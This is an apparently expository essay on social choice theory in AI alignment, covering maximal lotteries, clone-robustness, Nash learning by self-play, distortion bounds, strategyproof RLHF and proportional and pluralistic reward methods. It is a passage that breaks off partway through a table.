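When majorities form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them, and adding copies of a response can change which one. A rule that picks a response at random can instead divide the probability among the responses in the cycle. No deterministic rule satisfies both reinforcement and composition consistency, the stronger form of independence of clones. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, prove that a randomised rule can. Only one randomised rule satisfies both, and a family of training methods called Nash learning aims at the same rule.

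### What the theorem says

A lottery is a probability distribution over responses. Write f(R) for the set of lotteries that a rule accepts when R gives the share of voters holding each ranking. Reinforcement requires, for any two groups R′ and R″ and any λ between 0 and 1, that

f(R′) ∩ f(R″) ⊆ f(λR′ + (1 − λ)R″)

A lottery that both groups accept must remain acceptable when they merge, whatever their relative sizes.

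To define composition consistency, let B be a set of clones and b one of its members. Let p be any lottery the rule can return when b is the only clone included with the responses outside B, and let q be any lottery it can return from B alone. Combining them gives a lottery over the full set, in which each response outside B keeps its probability under p and each clone x gets probability p(b) · q(x). Composition consistency requires that the rule can return all of these combined lotteries, and no others, on the full set. For example, if b has probability 1/2 under p and a clone has probability 1/3 under q, that clone gets 1/6 in the combined lottery.

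The theorem also makes some background assumptions about the rule. When there are only two responses and everyone prefers the same one, the rule must pick it. Its results must satisfy a continuity condition, and if it accepts two lotteries, it must accept any mixture of them. It must also be decisive, which means that whenever it accepts several lotteries, an arbitrarily small change in the electorate can leave only one. Without decisiveness, a rule could also qualify by accepting every lottery that gives zero probability to any response that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

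Under these assumptions, the only rule with both properties returns maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. Brandl and Brandt extend the result to finite electorates. They also show that the result requires an unlimited supply of possible responses, since other rules can have both properties when the supply is finite.

### Why deterministic rules fail

The impossibility proof uses three responses and six small electorates:

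- In one, a third of the voters hold each of the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b.
- In three others, half the voters hold some ranking and the other half hold its reverse.
- In the fifth, half rank a, b, c and half rank b, c, a.
- In the sixth, half rank a, c, b and half rank b, a, c.

Symmetry and composition consistency force a and b to tie for first place in all six. In the fifth, for example, b and c are clones and everyone prefers b to c, so the choice is between a and b, and the voters are evenly split.

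A deterministic rule can express a tie only by returning all the tied winners, and in each case it returns both a and b. By reinforcement, it must then return both for every mixture of the six electorates. These mixtures fill a solid region in the space of possible electorates, and inside that region no small change in opinion breaks the tie, so the rule is not decisive. Brandl and Brandt prove that the conflict remains if independence of clones replaces composition consistency.

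Maximal lotteries avoid this problem because they distinguish between kinds of tie. In the first electorate, the only maximal lottery gives each response probability 1/3. In the fifth, every maximal lottery gives c probability 0. The two electorates therefore have no maximal lottery in common, so reinforcement does not constrain which lotteries are chosen for mixtures of the two.

Maximal lotteries satisfy reinforcement because the margins in a merged electorate are weighted averages of the margins in the two groups, so a lottery that nothing beats in either group is also unbeaten in the merged one. But reinforcement is a weaker requirement for lotteries than it sounds. It applies only when exactly the same lottery is maximal in both groups, so a response can have positive probability in each group and none in the merged one. In the merged-group example that Ranked Pairs and Schulze fail,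 response a gets 42 per cent of the probability in the first group and 100 per cent in the second, but c beats every other response in the merged group and gets all the probability.

### Why one response takes everything

Part of the uniqueness proof shows how these lotteries treat near-copies. Suppose that some rule, choosing between a and b, picks a with probability λ, strictly between 0 and 1. Add a response c so that a's supporters rank a, b, c and everyone else ranks c, b, a.

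Now a and b are clones. The pair has the same support against c that a had against b, so the pair can get probability λ, and a can get a share λ of that, which is λ². But b and c are also clones. Replacing them with a single response restores the original two-way choice, so λ² must be an allowed probability for a there too. Repeating the argument gives λ⁴, λ⁸ and so on, which shrink to zero. By continuity, the rule must also allow a lottery that gives b probability 1, and by the same reasoning one that gives a probability 1.

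A composition-consistent rule therefore gives all the probability to one of two responses, a or b, unless it treats them as tied. As the share of people who prefer a rises from zero to 100 per cent, the rule must switch from b to a at some point. Reinforcement implies that the switch happens at 50 per cent, and a longer argument extends this result to any number of responses.

Random dictatorship draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite, so each response's probability is the share of voters who rank it first. It satisfies reinforcement and is independent of clones, but it is not composition-consistent. Brandl and colleagues show that adding a third requirement, choosing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, excludes random dictatorship and again leaves only maximal lotteries.

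### The lottery for a, b and c

Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every response y,

Σ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0

This describes the best strategy in a two-player game. Each player secretly names a response, and the player who named x receives M(x, y) from the player who named y. The game is zero-sum, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some way of randomising never loses on average.

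In the running example from Procaccia and colleagues, a beats b by a margin of 0.28, b beats c by 0.28, and c beats a by 0.10. The lottery has to break even against each of the three, which gives three conditions:

- against a, 0.10 · p(c) = 0.28 · p(b);
- against b, 0.28 · p(a) = 0.28 · p(c);
- against c, 0.28 · p(b) = 0.10 · p(a).

The solution is about 0.42 for a, 0.15 for b and 0.42 for c. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response b gets the least because the margin between a and c is the smallest. The standard fit, by contrast, ranks c last.

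### Exact copies and near-copies

An exact copy of c has the same margins as c against a and b, and it ties with c. If a and b keep their probabilities, the lottery still breaks even against them however c and its copy divide the remaining 0.42, so every division is maximal.

Near-copies behave differently from exact copies. Halpern and colleagues note that approximate clones can affect the lottery however close the approximation is. Suppose 50.1 per cent of people prefer the copy to c, while the two do equally well against a and b. The copy then gets the whole 0.42, and c gets nothing. If 50.1 per cent preferred c instead, c would keep everything. The last row of the table describes a slightly less similar copy, which beats c 51 per cent of the time, a 56 per cent of the time instead of 55, and b 35 per cent of the time instead of 36.

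| | a | b | c | Copy | c and copy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.42 | – | 0.42 |
| Exact copy | 0.42 | 0.15 | any part of 0.42 | the rest | 0.42 |
| Copy preferred by a hair | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Copy with slightly different win rates | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Any composition-consistent rule would produce the same jump between c and its copy. It is also hard to say what a better outcome would be for each response separately. Robustness to approximate clones requires that existing scores barely change and that the copy's score be close to the original's. Probabilities cannot meet both conditions because they must add up to 1, so if a, b and c all kept their shares, nothing would be left for the copy.

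A more suitable requirement for a lottery is that the combined share of c and its copy stay close to c's original share. No published theorem covers this, but it can be derived from two results by Brandl and colleagues. Suppose there was only one maximal lottery before the copy was added. As the copy's win rates approach c's, the game approaches the one with an exact copy. By continuity, its maximal lotteries approach those of the exact-copy game, and by composition consistency all of those give a, b and the pair their original shares. So the pair's total approaches c's original share, even if the split between c and its copy keeps changing.

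The same reasoning applies to near-clones on ballots. If only a small share of voters rank anything between two responses, their win rates against any third response differ by at most that share. Maximal lotteries therefore have the stability that Delemazure suggested looking for in randomised rules, but only for the near-clones' total probability, not for each one's probability.

The condition that the original lottery be unique matters. If a and b tie exactly, every way of splitting the probability between them is a maximal lottery. Adding a near-copy of b that narrowly beats both then gives that copy all the probability, so the combined share of b and its near-copy may rise from half to all. Such ties are rare, and the lottery is always unique when an odd number of voters rank every response.

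Close contests are a more practical concern, because the closer they are, the more similar a copy has to be to leave the pair's total probability nearly unchanged. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, so that each gets a third of the probability. A copy of c that does one percentage point better than c against a and b, and also beats c, beats all three and gets all the probability. In the earlier a, b, c example, a one-point difference moved the pair's total by only 0.02.

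Maximal lotteries achieve this using only win rates, so unlike the weighted estimator, they don't require choosing an embedding or defining the boundary of the space of responses.

### Training towards the lottery by self-play

Linear programming can quickly find a maximal lottery over a short list of responses, but a language model can write far too many responses to list. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore treats language models as the players in a game. Two models answer the same prompt, and the first model's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer. The goal is a model that no other model beats more than half the time.

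Hollender and Kraiczy point out that this solution is a maximal lottery, because the two games' payoffs differ only by a scaling factor and an added constant. For example, a margin of 0.28 corresponds to a win rate of 64 per cent, and a margin of zero to 50 per cent.

The name "Nash" refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Developers approach it through self-play, with the model competing against its own answers. The version tested in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* is called Self-Play Preference Optimization and repeats three steps:

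1. Sample several responses to the prompt from the current model.
2. Reward each response with its average probability of beating the other samples.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make high-reward responses more likely.

The reward in step 2 is a Borda score, as in the standard fit, but the opponents come from the current model instead of a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, a duplicated answer keeps its extra weight throughout training. In self-play, if the model produces c too often, b earns a high reward for beating it and becomes more common, which in turn raises a's reward. At equilibrium, a, b and c each win half their comparisons with the model's output, so their probabilities stop changing.

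The method needs a model of pairwise preferences that can represent cycles, which a Bradley-Terry reward model cannot do. In a Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats every other response, so self-play would converge on that response, and any distortion that copies caused in the rewards would affect the result. Developers instead have to train a model that takes two responses together and predicts which one people prefer. If this model is flexible enough to learn each win rate separately, copies in the data do not distort the other win rates. A more limited network could still become less accurate on rare kinds of response in order to fit the common ones.

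### The colour experiments

*Jackpot!* compared the two approaches by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name its favourite colour. The researchers invented populations of voters and sampled 2,048 comparisons from each. They trained one copy of the model by standard RLHF and another by self-play.

| Population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only, three voters in five prefer blue | Blue | Blue |
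| The same voters with green added | Red | Blue |
| Three voters whose preferences form a cycle | One colour, which was green in this run | Each colour about a third of the time |

The paper presents the second row as a test with an irrelevant alternative. It is also a test with a clone, because every voter ranks green directly below red.

Adding a response can change the probabilities that maximal lotteries assign to the others. Blue was stable under self-play because it was a Condorcet winner with or without green. In the a, b, c example, however, a is certain to win against b alone, and adding c cuts its probability to 0.42. The paper describes maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives "in a probabilistic sense", but this property concerns the group's preferences between lotteries and does not prevent such changes.

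The experiments show that self-play can reach the predicted result in a language model, but the conditions were very favourable. The algorithm looked up each win rate in a table of the sampled comparisons, so it never had to predict people's opinion of an unfamiliar text. One tenth of each training batch was colours drawn evenly at random, so all three kept appearing in training, and there was no penalty for moving away from the original model. None of the tests included near-copies among responses that share probability, the case in which an individual response's share can jump.

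### What the KL penalty changes

In practice, developers usually add a KL penalty to Nash learning, as they do in RLHF, to keep the model close to a reference model. Each player then receives its win rate minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference. Halpern and colleagues report that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium condition is that the probability of each response y is proportional to

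π_ref(y) · e^(W(y)/τ)

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model and W(y) is its win rate against the equilibrium model itself.

This removes the jump between near-copies. Two responses with nearly equal win rates now get probabilities in nearly the same ratio as under the reference model. In the case where 50.1 per cent of people prefer the copy to c, the copy's win rate exceeds c's by only about 0.0004. Even with τ as low as 0.01, this difference raises the copy's odds relative to c by 4 per cent.

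The equilibrium condition also yields an apparently unpublished guarantee for near-copies. If a near-copy and an exact copy have the same reference probability, and their win rates against every response differ by at most η, then replacing one with the other changes the probability of any response, or any group of responses, by at most η/(2τ). The proof subtracts one equilibrium condition from the other. Because the game is zero-sum, the terms that could magnify the change cancel, leaving only the penalty and the difference η. If the win rates differ by at most one percentage point, the limit is 5 percentage points when τ is 0.1 and 50 when τ is 0.01. A larger τ tightens the guarantee but weakens the influence of people's preferences, a tradeoff that also applies to the penalty λ in the weighted estimator.

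Another drawback of the penalty is that it makes a group's share depend on how often the reference model would have given that answer. The table shows the total probability of answer c, across all its wordings, in two cases. In the first, the reference model gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each. In the second, it gives c probability 1/2, and a and b 1/4 each, as it would if it sampled uniformly from four texts, two of which were versions of c.

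| τ | c's total, reference probability of a third | c's total, reference probability of a half |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Without the penalty, the number of wordings has no effect. With τ at 0.1, the extra wording raises c's share by 11 percentage points. With τ at 1, the result is close to the reference model's output distribution.

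Adding a copy to the comparison data does not have this effect, because it does not change the reference model. A manipulator who can only add responses to the dataset therefore gains nothing, provided that the preference model still predicts the right win rates. But the effect does occur when the language model tends to phrase one answer in many ways. Standard RLHF has the same weakness in its last stage, in addition to any distortion in its rewards. Correcting it would require deciding which texts express the same answer, which would bring back the problem of choosing a distance.

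### Convergence and cost

Self-play does not necessarily converge. A model that always switched to the best reply to its latest answer would move from a to c, then to b, then back to a. Smaller steps reduce these swings, but the latest version of the model can still circle the equilibrium. The algorithm in *Jackpot!* therefore returns an equal mixture of all the versions produced during training. Game theorists have long known that in zero-sum games the average over many rounds approaches an equilibrium under suitable small updates. That result assumes exact updates, which neural networks do not make. Serving the mixture itself would also require storing every version and picking one at random for each answer.

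Each round also takes more computation than standard RLHF. With eight sampled responses, a reward model produces eight scores, whereas self-play needs a prediction for each of the 28 pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples, although developers could compare each response with only a few of the others.

Errors in the win rates matter less than the jumps suggest. Suppose every estimated win rate is within two percentage points of the truth. The computed lottery may still be far from the correct one, particularly in how it divides probability between near-copies, because that split depends on the sign of a tiny margin. But its estimated win rate against every response is at least 50 per cent, so its true win rate against each is at least 48 per cent.

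### Should a model answer at random?

Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial. They argue that randomness is easier to accept when a group makes similar decisions repeatedly, such as where to have lunch, because the results even out over time. They also point out that, apart from exact ties, a maximal lottery is random only when there is no Condorcet winner. Random dictatorship leaves the result to chance in almost every election.

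Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters and a standard model of political opinion, in which the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98 per cent with three candidates to 59 per cent with 50. A language model has far more possible responses, so one that beats all the others is less likely to exist. But with up to 30 candidates, the lotteries in those simulations spread their probability over fewer than four on average.

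*Jackpot!* accepts this and relies instead on the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this might be a collection of good summaries, and the paper considers any of them adequate. That is reasonable when the members differ in style or emphasis, but less convincing when they give incompatible advice. Two patients with the same symptoms could receive opposite medical recommendations, and a person who asks only once does not benefit from answers that balance out over a million users.

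Language models already choose their words at random in ordinary use, so the lottery would only change what the probabilities depend on. A deterministic method is still arbitrary when preferences form a cycle. In the colour experiment, standard RLHF named green every time, although there was no more reason to choose green than red or blue. The paper attributes such choices to chance during training.

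Developers who want consistent answers could have the model always give its most likely response, but that would discard the lottery. In the a, b, c example, a and c are equally likely, so a tiny error in training would decide between them. If c came in ten equally likely wordings, each would have a probability of about 0.04, and the model would always choose a single-worded a, or even a single-worded b, over c. Splitting an answer into copies would therefore hurt that answer, as it does under plurality voting.

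## Welfare, honest reporting and fair representation

Besides robustness to copied responses, developers may want responses that make people as well off as possible on average, annotators who have no reason to lie, and a fair share of the output for minority views. Researchers have mostly studied these goals without considering near-copies, but their formulas usually show how adding a copy would change the result.

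### How much welfare comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the welfare that a method loses because it uses only comparisons. In their model, each annotator gives every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(η · (u(x) − u(y))). The constant η describes how closely choices follow utilities. At η = 4.6, an annotator picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time.

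A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves with unlimited comparisons, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less than

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many responses. D is close to η/2 when η is large, and is about 2.3 at η = 4.6.

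Suppose 18.7 per cent of annotators value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. At η = 4.6, the few strong preferences for a balance the many weak ones against it, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The data therefore don't distinguish a from the other responses, even though its average utility is 0.187 and theirs is 0.081.

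Nash learning, which trains a model that no other model beats more than half the time, achieves a distortion of exactly D. Bradley-Terry reward learning does worse. Without a KL penalty, its distortion is at most D² (about 5.5 at η = 4.6) and, for large η, at least about η, which is twice the optimum.

These are worst cases, and the order can reverse on a particular population. Dividing the rewards in the a, b, c example by ln 100 gives utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, with η = 4.6. The average utilities are then 0.55 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.45 for c.

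| Method | Outcome | Average utility | Best utility divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit, no copies | a | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Standard fit, one extra copy of c | b | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Standard fit, four extra copies of a | c | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| Weighted fit with equal cells, with or without exact copies | a | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Nash learning, with or without exact copies | a mixture of all three | 0.50 | 1.10 |

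Nash learning has the best guarantee but loses to the weighted fit here, because it gives c as much probability as a.

### The weighted fit keeps the upper bound

The bound of D² holds for any distribution of comparison candidates. With exact win rates and unrestricted rewards, the weighted fit ranks responses as the standard fit would if the developers had sampled each response y with probability w(y). The weighted fit therefore has the same bound, although no one has published a theorem proving this.

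The proof by Gölz and colleagues carries over almost word for word. It replaces the S-shaped choice curve with straight lines. Let L be the curve's slope at zero, which is ¼, and let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and η, which is (σ(η) − ½)/η. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

η · (ℓu − Lv) ≤ σ(η · (u − v)) − ½ ≤ η · (Lu − ℓv)

Let U be a response's average utility, and let A be the weighted average of U over the responses in the dataset. Let x be the response that the weighted fit ranks first, and z the response with the highest U.

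1. The right-hand inequality, averaged over annotators and opponents, gives W(x) − ½ ≤ η · (L · U(x) − ℓ · A).
2. The left-hand inequality gives W(z) − ½ ≥ η · (ℓ · U(z) − L · A).
3. Since x ranks first, W(x) ≥ W(z), so ℓ · U(z) ≤ L · U(x) + (L − ℓ) · A.
4. The top response wins at least half its weighted comparisons, so step 1 also gives A ≤ (L/ℓ) · U(x).
5. Together, steps 3 and 4 give U(z) ≤ (L/ℓ)² · U(x), and L/ℓ equals D.

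The weights only have to be non-negative and add up to 1. The lower bound of about η also carries over, since three responses on a line can be positioned to have any positive weights. Clone-robustness therefore doesn't worsen worst-case welfare here, but it doesn't improve it either, because copies already cannot push the standard fit beyond D².

### Staying close to the original model

Copies can do much more damage when training must keep the language model close to its original version. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η under this constraint. Their construction relies on one response appearing very often as a candidate in comparisons, and they note that copying this response many times would have the same effect.

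An example at η = 4.6 shows how. The utilities are:

| Response | 5% of annotators | 95% of annotators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

Response a beats b 68 per cent of the time. Both usually lose to c, but b beats c 5.9 per cent of the time and a only 4.8 per cent. If each response appears once, the standard fit ranks a above b. With 40 versions of c in the pool, b's small advantage against c counts 40 times, and the fit ranks b above a.

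This would be harmless if the model could write c. But suppose the original model writes a and b equally often and almost never writes c, and the KL limit lets it shift probability freely between a and b but hardly any to c. RLHF then moves almost all the probability to b, which gives an average utility of about 0.05 when 0.19 was achievable. The weighted fit avoids this if the three cells are equal in size. It fails in the same way if c's cell covers more than about 94 per cent of the response space S, as an isolated response's cell might. Nash learning in effect compares a with b directly and chooses a. Its bound of D, relative to the best policy within the KL limit, holds for any such limit and any original model.

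RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if developers sample the two responses in a pair together instead of independently. Gölz and colleagues warn that this matters for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often. The weighted loss avoids the problem if every win rate is exact, because it gives each pair a weight of w(x) · w(y) regardless of how often annotators saw it. It loses this protection when most pairs never appear in the data.

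In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues give a more favourable account of RLHF. They clip the rewards to a limited range and find that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the distribution of responses in the comparison data and the distribution of responses that the original model writes. At a representative strength of the KL penalty, the distortion is about η · B, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions match, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant. In their plain-language summary, they conclude that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

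This result implies that weighting the responses can remove the mismatch created when somebody plants copies in the pool. But if the original model phrases c in ten ways, a matching dataset contains all ten, and weights that count them as one create a mismatch of up to ln 10, or about 2.3. An outlier can cause a larger mismatch. If its cell covers 45 per cent of S but the model writes that kind of text once in a thousand times, the mismatch is the logarithm of the ratio, about 6.1. Developers who sample their comparisons from the model they are about to train may therefore lose some of the welfare guarantee by adding distinctness weights.

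### Annotators who misreport

All these guarantees assume honest answers. The distinctness weights ignore what annotators say, so they cannot stop an annotator from lying.

The earlier five-person colour example shows this. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. If green has a weight of 0.25, red beats blue by 0.025 under the weighted fit. If one of blue's supporters pretends to prefer green to red, red's win rate against green falls from 100 to 80 per cent, and blue beats red by 0.025. If all three supporters lie in this way, blue wins whatever the weights are.

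In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem when each annotator's reward is linear in known features. They show that several existing methods for diverse annotators are not strategyproof, so an annotator can gain by lying. One of these methods maximises the sum of the annotators' fitted rewards. Suppose that response a has features (½, ½) and b has features (¾, 0), and that the two annotators' parameters are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both report honestly, the method chooses a, which gives each a reward of ½. If the first annotator instead reports (1, −1), the parameters sum to (1, 0) and the method chooses b, which gives the first annotator ¾ and the second 0.

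An annotator who exaggerates an opinion about a feature nobody cares much about can steer the model towards responses that are nearly worthless on average, even when excellent ones are available.

Guaranteeing honest reporting can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best average utility in the worst case. They prove this by turning the training problem into an election. By a classic theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed candidates. The first kind of rule may pick a candidate that only that voter likes, and the second may be limited to two candidates that are worthless to everyone.

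Random dictatorship reaches this limit when utilities cannot be negative. It draws each of the k annotators with probability 1/k and selects that person's favourite, whose average utility across all annotators is at least 1/k of the drawn annotator's highest possible utility. Averaged over the draw, this guarantees at least 1/k of the optimal welfare. Random dictatorship is also independent of clones, so honest reporting and clone-robustness are compatible in principle. However, with 1,000 annotators, it guarantees only 0.1 per cent of the optimal welfare.

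### A median of separate reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better guarantee by adding assumptions. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, needs to know who made each comparison, and works as follows:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence region around each annotator's fitted parameters.
3. Pick one point from each region and take the median of every parameter separately. Repeating this for every possible choice of points gives a set of plausible medians.
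4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Taking the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three annotators' parameters for politeness are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 if the third annotator reports 9 instead. The average would rise from 0.47 to 3.17.

With n comparisons per annotator and d features, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. It also depends on how thoroughly that annotator's comparisons cover everything the model might do. The loss in average utility is at most proportional to

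√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

with another coverage factor in the second term. Keeping that term constant while doubling the number of annotators takes four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

The main assumption is that developers can adjust each feature of the model's average behaviour independently of the others, for example making answers longer without changing their tone. The method also needs the annotators' median to approach their mean as more annotators join. Otherwise, it can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators have parameters (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). Everyone gives a response with features (1, 1, 1) a reward of 1 and a response with features (−1, −1, −1) a reward of −1. However many annotators join, if the groups stay equal in size, the median parameters are (−1, −1, −1), which put the second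 response ahead by six points.

Fitting each person separately can also make the method robust to clones, an advantage the paper does not discuss. Each fit covers only one person, so it contains no disagreement between people that copies could skew, and with enough data it recovers that person's parameters however many copies the dataset contains. The median then stays the same, and a near-copy gets almost the same reward as the original. Under these assumptions, approximate honesty and clone-robustness are compatible. With limited data, copies can still waste questions, because comparing two near-identical responses reveals little about anyone's parameters.

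### Liars and suppliers of copies

Kleine Buening and colleagues fix the compared responses in advance and let annotators change only their answers. Procaccia and colleagues let the pool of responses change but assume that win rates reflect honest answers. The two threats can come from different parties, such as a company that floods the pool with responses but labels none, and an annotator who lies but adds no responses. The next table compares how the methods handle both threats, assuming enough data for accurate estimates.

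| Method | A lying annotator | A supplier of near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | Can change the result | Can change the result |
| Weighted fit | Can change the result | Has little effect on rewards |
| Nash learning | Can change the result | Has little effect on the copies' combined share, barring ties |
| Random dictatorship | Cannot gain | Has little effect on the copies' combined share |
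| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Can gain little | Has little effect on rewards |

The weighted fit remains exposed to someone who both supplies a copy and judges it.

### Which choices matter in use

A pool of training responses may not resemble what users later see. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, therefore measure welfare over the choices a model makes in deployment. Each choice z is between two responses, and α_z is the difference between their features. The impact of a model with parameters θ is

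ψ(θ) = average over z of α_z · [σ(α_z · θ) − ½]

A person with parameters θ_n gains θ_n · ψ(θ) compared with tossing a coin each time. Average welfare is therefore linear in ψ, and the achievable impacts form a convex set. Developers can maximise welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, a constraint that would be awkward to express using model parameters.

By this measure, a shift in rewards matters only if it changes what users receive. Robustness to approximate clones is stricter than welfare requires, because it limits changes to the reward of every response in the pool, including those the model would never write. The distinctness weights also count every part of S equally, whereas the effect on welfare depends on how often each choice arises. If users often face the same choice in different wordings, every instance should count.

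Wojtowicz and colleagues also identify methods that are strategyproof and respect unanimity. One takes a separate vote on each deployment choice and ignores how strongly people feel. Another is random dictatorship, and a single model can reproduce its expected impact. The dictatorship theorem does not apply to voting on each choice, because each vote has only two options. But clones can cause a problem only when a model chooses among at least three responses, and this result does not show how to combine honest voting with protection against clones in that case.

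### Giving each view its share

Maximising average utility can leave a minority with nothing. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, both RLHF and Nash learning without a KL penalty always give the first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method that divides the model's answers more evenly, with four properties:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up people's rankings never lowers its probability.
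- **Pareto efficiency:** the policy respects unanimous preferences.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response's probability is at least some fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. The guaranteed α can depend on the population.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that makes up a share s of the population cannot raise its favourite response's probability above (1 + s)/2 by lying.

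Random dictatorship has all four properties, with α equal to 1, but it requires data on people's first choices. Populations with different first choices can produce the same pairwise win rates, so the method instead uses an upper limit on the share of people who rank each response first. If 55 per cent of people prefer c to a, for example, at most 45 per cent can have a as their favourite. The upper limit for a response x, written u(x), is therefore its lowest win rate against any other response. The method gives each response x a probability proportional to u(x).

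This rule is not robust to copies. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a to b, so that 60 per cent of the model's responses are a. If an exact copy of b is added, u is still 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and it is also 0.4 for the copy. The two versions of b then make up 57 per cent of responses, and ten versions would make up 87 per cent. The limit on manipulation would keep b's share to at most 70 per cent if its supporters could only lie about their preferences, but it applies to one response at a time and does not cover added copies.

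In the a, b, c example, the method comes close to people's true first choices until someone adds copies:

| | a | b | c, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators who like it best | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Probability with no copies | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Probability with one exact copy of c | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| Probability with ten versions of c | 10% | 8% | 82% |

A copy that everyone likes less than the original does no harm, since its lowest win rate is zero. Copies do the most harm when people cannot tell them apart from the original.

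Multiplying u(x) by the distinctness weight w(x) would restore the original shares in this example if the three cells were equal. If c's cell covered half of S, however, the shares would be 29, 24 and 47 per cent even without a copy, because they would reflect the geometry of the embedding as well as the population. Grouping the versions of an answer before applying the rule would avoid this, if developers can tell which responses belong together. There is no known test of either remedy.

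Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. If 60 per cent of people like a best, a Condorcet-consistent rule must always choose a, so the favourites of the other 40 per cent are never chosen. Kim and colleagues let developers move gradually from proportionality to majority rule by multiplying u(x) by e^(t·u(x)). At t = 0 the method is as proportional as it can be, and as t grows it approaches a rule that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one.

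They tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. The win rates in the table are against random choice for the films and against the untrained model for the other tasks. The last column divides each group's share of the output by its share of the population and gives the lowest result.

| Task | Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio |
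|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional, t = 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Films | RLHF | 0.78 | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 0.77 | 0 |
| Favourite colour | Proportional, t = 0 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Favourite colour | DPO | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Answers at different levels of expertise | Proportional, t = 0 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Answers at different levels of expertise | DPO | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Answers in different styles | Proportional, t = 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
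| Answers in different styles | DPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |

The trade-off is clear for films and colours but slight for ordinary text. In the last two tasks, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences. It also sorted the trained model's answers into groups, which adds noise. In the film test, a group that lied raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 under the proportional method at t = 1. None of the experiments added copies.

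### Several reward models instead of one

Developers could also preserve disagreement instead of averaging it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) fits a small weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses x and y, the functions that score x above y have a share of the total weight equal to the share of people who prefer x. Developers can train one language model on each function, then pick a model at random in proportion to its weight, let users choose one, or show them answers from several.

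Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, but an average squared error of at most ε never requires more than a constant times 1/ε functions. The researchers build the ensemble one function at a time, training each new reward function on the disagreement that the existing ones don't capture. In their experiments, the ensembles were better calibrated than any single reward function could be. They also prove that developers can remove functions that clash badly with most people's preferences without losing much accuracy.

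The ensemble does not reveal how large each group really is. These two reproduce the win rates of the a, b, c example exactly, to two decimal places:

| Ranking | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 28% | 28% |
| a, c, b | 17% | 8.5% |
| b, a, c | 0 | 8.5% |
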